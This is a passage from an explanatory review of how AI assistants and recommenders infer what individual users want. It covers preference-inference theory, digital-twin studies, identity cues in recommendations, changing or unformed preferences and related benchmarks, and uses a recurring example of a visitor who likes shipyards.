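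Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose that as p rises from 0 towards 1, v rises from 2 towards 3, because the more tempting videos are also better. The user then benefits most when p is about 0.55 and she watches about six videos per visit. A site that aims for the longest visits will push p to about 0.9, where she watches 14 or 15 videos and gets no benefit.

These conclusions depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective side's wishes are the person's real ones. The numbers also differ between people, and they note that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no such trouble. If most people who watch ship videos for three hours regret it, a site that has learned this may show fewer of them to the shipyard user, who watches that long because she is interested.

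### Inferring motives from computer use

Language models have made it easier to look for motives directly. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes screenshots while a person works. Language models turn the screenshots into factual observations, look for observations from the same day that repeat or conflict, and propose a motive that would explain them. One observation can support several motives. The software repeats the process across days to find motives that recur. An existing method reported that one participant used a particular timer website when working. The new software inferred that she often used productivity tools in reaction to tasks that had already piled up.

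Nine people recorded at least four days of computer use and rated statements that the two methods had produced about them, on a scale from −3 to 3. Across 174 ratings, the new software's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the existing method's. They averaged lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. The difference in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance, but with so few participants, the new software could still be less accurate.

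In a second test, an assistant called Dawn proposed ways to help 12 other people with their work. It based half of its 140 proposals on inferred motives and half on facts about the task. For one student preparing a research presentation, the facts led to an outline. The inferred motives, which included a worry about gaps in her knowledge, led to a set of practice questions from an imaginary committee. On a scale from 1 to 7, proposals based on motives averaged 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those based on facts. Both kinds averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

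These results suggest that guesses about motives can improve help without making it less practical. They are weaker evidence that the software identified what was particular to each person. Participants rated statements derived from their own screens, but many students would agree that they put off difficult tasks. Showing participants statements written about someone else would have tested whether the statements were specific to each person, much as *Rethinking Personalized Generation* did by swapping users' settings.

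The software inferred from screenshots that one participant's time cooking with friends was harming his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was a problem. The screenshots showed what he did, but the judgement that he should have been working rested on an assumption about how researchers ought to spend their time. Zhao and colleagues also found that the software tended to over-interpret behaviour, and that a few days of data could be misleading. One participant's results were skewed because her data came only from spring break.

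Other systems build in such assumptions explicitly. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose goals that would explain a person's actions, and rewards it for goals that make those actions likely. In the household tests, the reward can also include a common-sense prior so that the model avoids absurd goals, such as putting food in a dishwasher. The prior also gives low probability to goals like setting a table with very different numbers of plates and forks. This helps with most households, but it would make the model slower to help someone laying out plates for a painting class. The prior is optional, and in a simpler test environment Zhang and colleagues treated all goals as equally likely.

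### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a set of preferences and a "planner" that turns those preferences into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts.

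Suppose the shipyard user visits a shipyard in every city. She may like shipyards and choose well, hate them and always choose what she likes least, or have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same visits, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching her longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any preferences can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So whatever an assistant does for her, some preferences consistent with her behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

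Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Changing "likes shipyards and chooses well" to "hates shipyards and chooses badly" only requires reversing two signs, which takes hardly any extra code. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person is long, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

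People often agree about what others want, and few would believe that the shipyard user hates shipyards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Designers can give a system similar assumptions, so the theorem doesn't make inference hopeless, but part of any conclusion about a user still comes from a theory of how people err. Asking the user doesn't remove the need for such a theory, since her answer is also behaviour and the assistant has to assume that she meant it.

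Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard theories of how people choose, including perfect choice and the exponential rule, are all too simple for real people. They calculate how far behaviour can depart from each theory before the inference fails. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the theory can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. It also shows that, under some further assumptions, the error in the preferences grows only in proportion to the error in the theory. In its experiments with several kinds of bias, better theories consistently gave better inferences.

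*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that using the exponential rule for people who didn't follow it damaged the inference far more than their irrationality itself did. For example, a traveller who plans only an hour ahead might always end up in the café by the station, although she would enjoy the shipyard across the harbour more. A program that assumes she weighed up the whole city will conclude that she prefers the café. If it knew that she planned only an hour ahead, it could infer little from the same visits about how much she would enjoy the shipyard.

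A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the program takes a person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what they want. Suppose the shipyard tour had sold out and the user booked the maritime museum instead. If the log doesn't record that the tour was full, the program will treat her booking as evidence that she prefers museums to shipyards.

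Collecting more of the same data may not solve these problems. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from how each one seems to turn out. Suppose she registers only half of her good experiences. Two attractions that please her 80 and 60 percent of the time then seem to please her 40 and 30 percent of the time. A second person has the same starting beliefs and perceives her experiences accurately, but lives in a city where the attractions really do please her 40 and 30 percent of the time. Both people will make choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that sees only choices can distinguish the two people better than chance. In simulations, three methods scored 50 percent with up to 800 choices per person.

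An observer who also saw how each visit turned out could tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues also suggest intervening. People with confirmation bias tend to discount the failures of an option they strongly expect to be good. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it while a biased person keeps going back. In simulation, about 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two groups well. The test doesn't work at all for the person who registers half of her good experiences, and the researchers consider it far too disruptive for real users. They leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

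### When a rare choice looks like a mistake

A theory of how people make mistakes particularly disadvantages unusual users, because a choice that few people would want to make looks like a mistake. Suppose 2 percent of a site's visitors want shipyards, the rest want museums, and 5 percent of choices between the two are mistakes, such as a tap on the wrong picture. Among 1,000 visitors, 20 want shipyards and 19 of them choose shipyards. Of the 980 who want museums, 49 choose shipyards by mistake. A visitor who has chosen shipyards once therefore has only a 28 percent chance of wanting them (19 out of 68).

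If the site ignores all 68 choices, it handles 49 people correctly and 19 incorrectly. That gives the fewest errors, but all 19 affect people who wanted a shipyard and said so. A single choice is more likely to be a wish than a slip only if the share of people who want the option is larger than the share of choices that are slips.

A repeated choice is much stronger evidence if slips are independent. Someone who wants shipyards chooses them twice with probability 0.95², and someone who doesn't with probability 0.05². The chance that the visitor wants shipyards then rises to 88 percent. But slips often share a cause. For example, the shipyard button may sit where people expect the museum button, or a child may be using the account. The last column of the table assumes that after one slip, the chance of another is 60 percent.

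| Share of people who want the option | After one choice | After two choices, independent slips | After two choices, correlated slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 78% |
| 2% | 28% | 88% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 3% |

Correlated slips hardly matter for a common preference, but for one that 2 percent of people share, they remove most of the evidence the second choice would otherwise provide. If slips repeated every time, the second choice would add no evidence and the figure would stay at 28 percent.

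The slip rate is usually estimated from other people too. If this user is careful and slips only 1 percent of the time, her first choice of shipyards should raise the probability that she wants them to 67 percent. A site that applies the average rate to her will treat a deliberate choice as a probable accident. If it then stops showing her shipyards, she can't choose them a second time, which would have corrected the site's estimate.

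Assuming that slips are independent also fails some users. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated, systematic errors mislead methods designed only for random ones. The smoker who wants to quit buys cigarettes every day, and a program that treats each purchase as independent evidence will soon infer with near certainty that he is happy to smoke. If the program treats repetition as habit instead, it interprets his purchases correctly but may dismiss the shipyard user's tenth visit to a dock as mere habit.

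Choices made in different circumstances are more informative than repeated choices in the same ones, because they are less likely to share a cause of error. A misplaced button might explain two taps on the same page, but it wouldn't explain a tap, a search on another device and a paid booking. Deliberate acts are also less likely to be mistakes. Few people pay a deposit for a shipyard tour by accident, or type "working shipyards" into a request when they mean museums.

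## Whether more personal data makes a prediction individual

Assistants and recommenders often have much more data about a person than one choice, such as months of searches, purchases and conversations. A program given all of this can still predict much the same thing for everyone. Individuation is the degree to which predictions vary between people in the ways the people themselves do. It is separate from accuracy, because a program can be right on average while treating everyone as nearly identical.

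Suppose ten visitors rate their interest in shipyards from 1 to 7. Nine of them give a 2 and the shipyard user gives a 7. Two programs try to predict the ratings:

| | Nine other visitors | Shipyard user | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | all 2 | 7 | | | |
| Program A | one 1, one 3, seven 2s | 2 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Program B | all 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 |

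Accuracy here is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the width of the scale, which is 6 points. The correlation compares predictions with actual ratings across the ten people. It is 1 when the two have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Program A is more accurate, but its predictions contain no information about who likes shipyards. Program B predicts a point too high for nine people but correctly identifies the one who likes shipyards. A travel site deciding whom to offer a shipyard tour would do better with Program B.

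### Digital twins built from 500 answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities on real people. A digital twin here is a language model that is given one person's earlier answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The 1,784 American participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and spending, which took almost two and a half hours on average. They then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as willingness to share a news story or to apply for a job. Each person's twin, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

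| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Random answers score 0.629 because a short scale limits how wrong an answer can be. The full twins, which were given demographic facts about a person and hundreds of that person's other answers, scored 0.119 higher. A model given no information about the person scored 0.105 higher than random. Adding demographic facts raised the score by another 0.012, and adding the other answers raised it by 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

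The correlations are more favourable to personal data. They rose from 0.15 with demographics to 0.20 with everything, so the extra answers helped the model rank people. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, accounting for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The model with no personal information scored above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

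Peng and colleagues give an example in which the ranking improves but accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics predict 3 for both, while twins built from the full data predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full-data twins put the two people in the right order.

The researchers call one fault of the twins insufficient individuation. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the model given no personal information, and by 0.252 from those of the people they were imitating. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another fault is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closest to those of the twins built from demographics, at a distance of 0.132, so adding hundreds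 of personal answers had moved them only a little from what the model predicts for someone of that age, income and politics.

These distances make the twins look somewhat worse than they are. People don't answer consistently, so even an ideal twin would differ from its human at times. A narrow spread is also the right response to weak evidence, for the same reason that shrinkage reduces total error. If the best available evidence correlates at 0.20 with people's real answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error have only a fifth of the spread of those answers. Twins that vary too little may therefore have had little useful evidence.

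Peng and colleagues found signs of this. They trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same personal data, plus up to 650 participants' actual answers to each new question. The twins never saw those answers. The program's predictions still correlated with participants' answers at less than 0.29. The twins did about as well with a summary a tenth as long as the full record. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the original survey did not significantly improve their predictions.

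### Why earlier results looked better

Earlier studies were much more encouraging. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model imitate them. They have since rerun the study with a newer model. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original simulations scored 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, compared with about 70 percent for simulations based on demographics. Twin-2K-500's developers, whose dataset Peng and colleagues used for their twins, reported 88 percent on other questions.

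Both headline figures are the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. The Twin-2K-500 twins, for example, had an accuracy of 72 percent before this adjustment. The adjustment reasonably allows for people's inconsistency, but it doesn't show how much of the score requires knowing anything about the person. In the newer version of Park and colleagues' study, predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 75 percent for the most common answer alone.

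The two studies also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues correlated predicted and actual answers across people, separately for each question. The original interview study did so across questions for each person, which gives high figures even when the predictions aren't specific to that person. Nearly everyone approves of honesty more than shoplifting, so a program that gives everybody the average person's answers will still correlate with most people's answers.

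Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent. Correlations across questions were medium to large. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

### Relevant data and newer models

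Park and colleagues' newer results are also good by stricter standards. The team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations and tested them on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
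| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics again added almost nothing. Interviews and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. Simulations built from demographics agreed with a model that knew nothing about the person 75 percent of the time, and with the person only 61 percent. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with that model 64 percent of the time, and with the person 73 percent. They also agreed with the person more often than with a demographic stereotype, though only by 3.6 percentage points.

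Language models can therefore tailor predictions to individuals, at least on some questions. The most likely reason these results differ from Peng and colleagues' is that the personal data was more closely related to what the model had to predict. The interviews covered work, religion, family and politics, as the survey does. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still revealed the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and provided evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues mostly put people in situations that had little to do with their earlier answers. The newer model may also have helped.

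Personal data didn't improve predictions in games where participants could win real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The model predicted that people would act more like rational earners than they did, and adding personal data did not correct this.

The amount of data mattered less than its relevance. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Zhang and Ma found that selected answers related to personality predicted people's personality scores nearly as well as their whole record, while demographics did much worse.

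The results of fine-tuning, or training a model further on human answers, also depend on the data about each person. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 75.2 percent with interviews and survey answers but only 62.2 percent with demographics. Some of the gains reported for fine-tuning concern groups, not individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes models that, after training on 2.9 million survey responses, matched the distribution of people's answers in new studies 12 to 13 percent better than GPT-4o did. A model can correctly predict that 2 percent of visitors want shipyards and still be wrong about which visitors do. The same paper reports that on another benchmark, Psych-201, describing a person to a standard chat model did not improve its predictions of individuals.

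### People at the ends of a trait

An average also doesn't show which people are predicted less accurately. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, examined this with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people. Each model answered a 60-question personality test as each person, and the researchers compared the trait scores, which run from 1 to 5, with the person's real ones.

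One of the two main baselines drew each score at random from the distribution found in a survey of over 130,000 internet users. In the other, the same models took the test without reading any posts.

GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. But its error was 0.58 without any posts, and two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had errors of 0.47 without them. Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat. If the scores of the people tested follow the same bell curve as the survey scores, the average error from random draws is about 40 percent higher than from giving everyone the average score.

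GPT-4's average of 0.50 combined very different results:

| People, by actual openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

Half of the people in this sample scored at least 4.25 on openness. A model that rated everyone as fairly open would do well for high scorers even if it had learned nothing from the posts. For the least open quarter, GPT-4 did worse than random draws. Most combinations of model and trait gave reasonable results for people in the middle of the range and poor ones at one end or both. GPT-4 on agreeableness was the clearest exception.

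More text did not reliably improve predictions. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models increasing amounts of text from the longest collections of posts, errors fell for some people and traits, rose for others and often fluctuated. They also gave the models each person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could then reproduce high and low extraversion and neuroticism well, but the smaller models still did poorly at either the high or the low end. Part of the difficulty was therefore in using information about an unusual person, even when it was stated directly.

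These models are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), and three of them, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Di Cursi and colleagues expect newer proprietary models to handle long texts and explicit profiles better. The study also had only about 30 people at each end of a trait. But Zhang and Ma found that 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 also tended to guess too close to the middle, too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones. This bias was weakest when the models had answers relevant to the trait.

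### Assistants trained on simulated people

If real users' data are scarce, developers can have a language model invent users. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 characters with backgrounds drawn from US census statistics. Each character lived through a simulated week and reacted to an assistant's unprompted suggestions, such as a reminder during cooking. The researchers used about 100,000 examples from these simulations to train a small assistant to recognise five kinds of preference, including when to interrupt and how much control to leave to the user. The assistant then adapts to each real user by shifting its internal activity away from responses they rejected and towards what they asked for in their feedback.

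Increasing the number of characters from 10 to 100 improved the assistant's timing and overall ratings, but increasing it to 1,000 made both slightly worse. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra characters mostly repeated preferences already in the data. The digital-twin studies make this plausible, since a model that portrays real people as too similar will probably do the same with invented ones.

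In a test with 34 people, participants preferred the trained assistant's response to an untrained one's in 62 percent of comparisons. But the trained assistant had not fitted its responses to these participants, so the result shows that they suited people in general better. Participants' comments showed that they cared about the same things, such as timing and control, but wanted different things from the assistant. Xuan and colleagues conclude that simulated people can teach an assistant which kinds of preference matter, but not what a given user wants. For example, an assistant could learn from simulated people that visitors differ in the sights they like, but it would still have to find out that a particular visitor likes shipyards.

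### How one sentence about identity changes a list

Adding information can also make a recommendation less individual. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B a list of 25 films or songs a user had liked and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one extra sentence giving the user's gender, age group or both. Because any change of wording can alter a model's output, they also tried three rephrasings without identity information.

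Their measure of change is 0 when two lists are identical and grows as items or their order change. Rephrasing alone produced scores between 0.45 and 0.61. The identity sentence produced scores 0.03 to 0.08 higher than that for all three models, on both films and music. Most of the change was therefore ordinary sensitivity to wording.

Adding the identity sentence moved the recommendations towards the group's usual items, although the user's history was the same. Gan and Dong measured this by subtracting each recommended item's popularity among all users from its popularity within the user's group, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference rose in every setting, by 0.055 to 0.068.

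In Gan and Dong's remedy, the model proposes 30 items, and all but the first five are reordered to move up those less popular in the user's group. The reordering is stronger for users whose histories are unusual for their group, because a woman who mostly likes what other women like loses little from the shift. The remedy cut the average shift from 0.061 to 0.023. The share of users whose top 20 contained something they went on to like rose from 84 to 88 percent, although a measure of how well the whole list was ordered fell slightly. A cruder version that penalised items popular with everyone reduced that share to 74 percent.

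All of these lists came from requests that included the identity sentence, so the gain shows that reordering helped, but not that the sentence had made the recommendations worse.

### When group membership is evidence

A person's group can be useful evidence of what they want. Suppose 15 percent of male visitors to the port city want to see shipyards and 5 percent of female visitors do. If an assistant has no other information about the visitors, it is right to consider a man three times as likely as a woman to want this. Membership in a more relevant group, such as naval engineers, would be better evidence.

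Suppose a man and a woman each have a search history that is 100 times as likely to come from someone who wants shipyards as from someone who doesn't. Bayes' rule raises the probability of wanting shipyards to 95 percent for him and 84 percent for her. If the history is 1,000 times as likely, the figures are 99 and 98 percent. As with shrinkage, more evidence about the person makes the group matter less.

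Group membership displaces better evidence when a system gives it more weight than this. A model might treat the woman as a typical female visitor despite her record, or it might count the same fact twice. A list of 25 films that she liked already reflects whatever influence her age and gender have had on her taste in films. In some cases the record leaves the group nothing to add:

P(wants shipyards given record and group) = P(wants shipyards given record)

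If she has booked three shipyard tours, for example, the assistant probably learns nothing more about her from knowing how many other women would book one.

Developers can check for displacement by predicting choices that users have already made, with and without the group information, and comparing the results at each length of record. They have to look separately at people whose choices differ from their group's, since an average over all users can hide those people's losses.

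## Preferences that are new, changed or not yet formed

Even a long record of someone's choices doesn't help if it contains no evidence of what she wants now. This can happen in four ways, and past or typical behaviour misleads an assistant differently in each.

The shipyard user may have loved shipyards for twenty years and opened her account yesterday. Her preference is settled, but the assistant has not yet observed it. This is the cold-start problem, and ordinary learning can solve it. The assistant starts from what most visitors want, guesses wrong, and improves as she supplies evidence.

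Her preference may instead have changed. If she toured museums for ten years but came to prefer shipyards last winter, typical behaviour and her own record both still point to museums. An assistant relying on them will infer the wrong preference, and a longer record will make it more confident in that inference.

A preference may also still be forming. Suppose a user planning her weekend has read a novel about shipbuilders and is curious about the docks, but doesn't know whether she would enjoy a day there. She has no settled preference for the assistant to infer, and if it fills the weekend with museums, she may never develop one.

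Finally, she may want something that appears in no one's data, such as recording the sound of hulls under construction. A program can't infer this wish from other people's choices and may have no way to represent it.

### Goals missing from the list

Because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero, whatever the person does. Suppose an assistant considers only museums, restaurants and shipyards as possible goals. It cannot infer that the sound recordist wants to record sounds, even after the recordist walks past the galleries, skips lunch, stands for an hour outside a closed shed and leaves a shipyard tour halfway because the guide keeps talking.

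| Goal | Prior | Chance of this behaviour | Product | Probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 21% |
| Restaurants | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 10% |
| Shipyards | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 69% |
| Recording sounds | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

After a second day like this one, the probability of shipyards rises to 98 percent, even though that goal fits her behaviour badly, because the other two fit it even worse. Scaling the products to add up to 100 percent hides how small they all were. A designer could reserve a little probability for "something else", but would then have to estimate how people behave when they want something unspecified.

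*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats a poor fit as a sign that the person may want something not on the robot's list of goals. In the exponential rule for how people choose, a number β sets how closely a person's actions follow the goal. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the goal. If the person wants something on the list, her actions come close to the best ones for that goal, and a high β fits. If she wants something else, her actions look almost random under every listed goal, so the best-fitting β is low for all of them. The robot can then stop and ask what she means, or disregard the input.

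The test used a robot arm that carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three concerns: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the participants were trying to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right goal. When they were trying to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent, the probabilities spread almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β.

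In a further study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. A standard program with a fixed β treated every push as information about the features included in its model. For example, it changed its estimate of how much people cared about the table when they were only trying to hold the cup upright. The new program learned less from pushes that didn't fit its features, and its movements ended up closer to the intended ones. When the model included the relevant feature, the two programs performed about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new program, but no significant improvement in how well the robot understood them, which is unsurprising because detecting that a goal is missing doesn't identify it.

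A low β does not always appear when a person's goal is missing from the robot's list. From a different starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from people's bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. The sound recordist would be misread in the same way if she spent whole days at shipyards. A low β can also appear when the goal is on the list but the robot has the wrong theory of how people act. Most participants who wanted the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot expected them to lower it immediately, so single demonstrations looked noisy.

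Bobu and colleagues expect detection to become harder as the list of goals grows, because some wrong goal will usually fit a single piece of evidence. This matters for language models because they can put almost any goal into words. A model is unlikely to give a wish like the sound recordist's a probability of exactly zero, but it can nearly always find a more familiar goal that fits one request. Only varied evidence from the same person would rule out that familiar goal.

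### Weighting recent choices

When a preference has changed, old evidence is harmful, and the obvious remedy is to give recent evidence more weight. A simple rule moves the estimate part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (new reading − old estimate)

Suppose the shipyard user wanted 2 hours at the docks on each of twenty trips, and the estimate has settled at 2. The table compares a lasting change, where she then wants 8 hours on every trip, with a single reading of 8 that comes from helping with a school project.

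| Weight on the newest reading (λ) | Estimate after five trips at 8 hours | Estimate after one stray reading |
|---|---|---|
| All trips count equally | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 |

A rule that adapts quickly to a real change in preferences also overreacts to accidental behaviour. The best λ depends on how often people's preferences change compared with how often readings are misleading. Designers usually have to estimate both from other users, so a rule that suits people with stable tastes will be slow to adapt to someone whose tastes have just changed.

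Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and scarcity temporarily change what people want, while ageing reorders their priorities over decades. Choosing an option also often makes people value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A single measurement of someone's preferences can't show which of these changes has happened.

Other apparent changes in preference come from the situation. If the shipyard user visits docks alone and museums with her mother, her record makes her preferences look inconsistent. Giving recent trips more weight would make the assistant plan for the last trip's circumstances. The assistant needs to find the earlier trips that resemble the coming one.

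*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can infer preferences that depend on a user's circumstances. A model invented 252 people with such preferences. One researcher, for instance, wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and on computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The simulated users revealed their preferences gradually, through feedback on an assistant's answers. The model being tested read eight earlier conversations and a new request, then had to state the unspoken preference that applied.

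The 756 cases are split equally among three types. In "consistent" cases, at least one earlier conversation shows the relevant preference. "Contrastive" cases add a conflicting preference from another context, and "changing" cases add an older, opposite preference from the same context. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the model's answer that was correct with the share of the true preference that the answer captured.

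| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Given only the relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

Eight of the ten models did better on changing cases than on consistent ones. Kim and colleagues found that this was because models relied most on the latest conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones in changing cases. The better scores therefore don't necessarily show that the models handle changes of mind well. A model that relies on the latest conversations would also mistake the preferences of the shipyard user's last companion for the user's own.

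Finding the relevant conversations was a large part of the difficulty, since the models' overall scores rose by roughly 18 to 30 points when they received only those. Acting on a known preference was much easier. When Kim and colleagues supplied the preference, even the weakest model's responses averaged 7.4 out of 10 for how well they fit it, and the best model's averaged 9.7. They also examined 50 of the worst inferences from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had usually applied a preference from the wrong context. Half of Llama 3.1 405B's errors came from relying on the request alone or on common sense, which amounts to assuming that the user wants what people typically want.

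The models tested are from early 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. However, every preference could be inferred from the simulated users' responses, while real users may never give the feedback that would reveal what they want.

### When the user has no answer yet

An assistant that doubts its inference can ask the user, but this fails if the user has no answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice hiker buying boots. Lug depth affects which terrain a boot can handle, but a hiker who has never heard of it can't say what depth she wants.

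They borrow a distinction from economics between "search", "experience" and "credence" features. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples before they can state one about an experience feature, and they need an explanation for a credence feature. In the port city, the user can state her budget. She may need to see photographs before she knows whether she prefers ships in dry dock or afloat. She won't care about the hour of her visit until someone explains that a launch may have to wait for high tide.

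To check that people differ in this way, the researchers asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after asking for examples and in 75 percent after asking for an explanation. Any non-empty answer counted as a preference, so the figures don't show how many of these preferences would have stayed the same if the participants had gone to a shop.

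Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a test in which an assistant talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper's target is the last item that a real person bought or rated highly, but the shopper knows only a few of its features at first. The shopper becomes aware of more if the assistant asks a suitable question or offers a suitable example or explanation. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target from the five items, judging only by the features the shopper has learned to care about.

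| Share of shoppers who picked the target | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 percent when it received all the preferences at the start, compared with 27.6 percent in conversation, so searching was not the main obstacle. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 percent with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7 percent with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but didn't volunteer explanations. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already stated.

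GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36 to 46 percent when the researchers replaced its descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue. But when they gave GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b each shopper's earlier ratings, both models scored lower on clothes, films and books.

CoShop is better evidence about preferences people don't know how to express than about preferences that don't exist yet. Its shoppers have a fixed target, so a conversation can only uncover what they already want, and they never revise a preference once they become aware of it. CoShop sorts features using purchase histories, which gives some odd results. For example, every simulated reader needs a technical explanation before caring who wrote a book, which may have lowered the scores for books. The models are also older than today's best.

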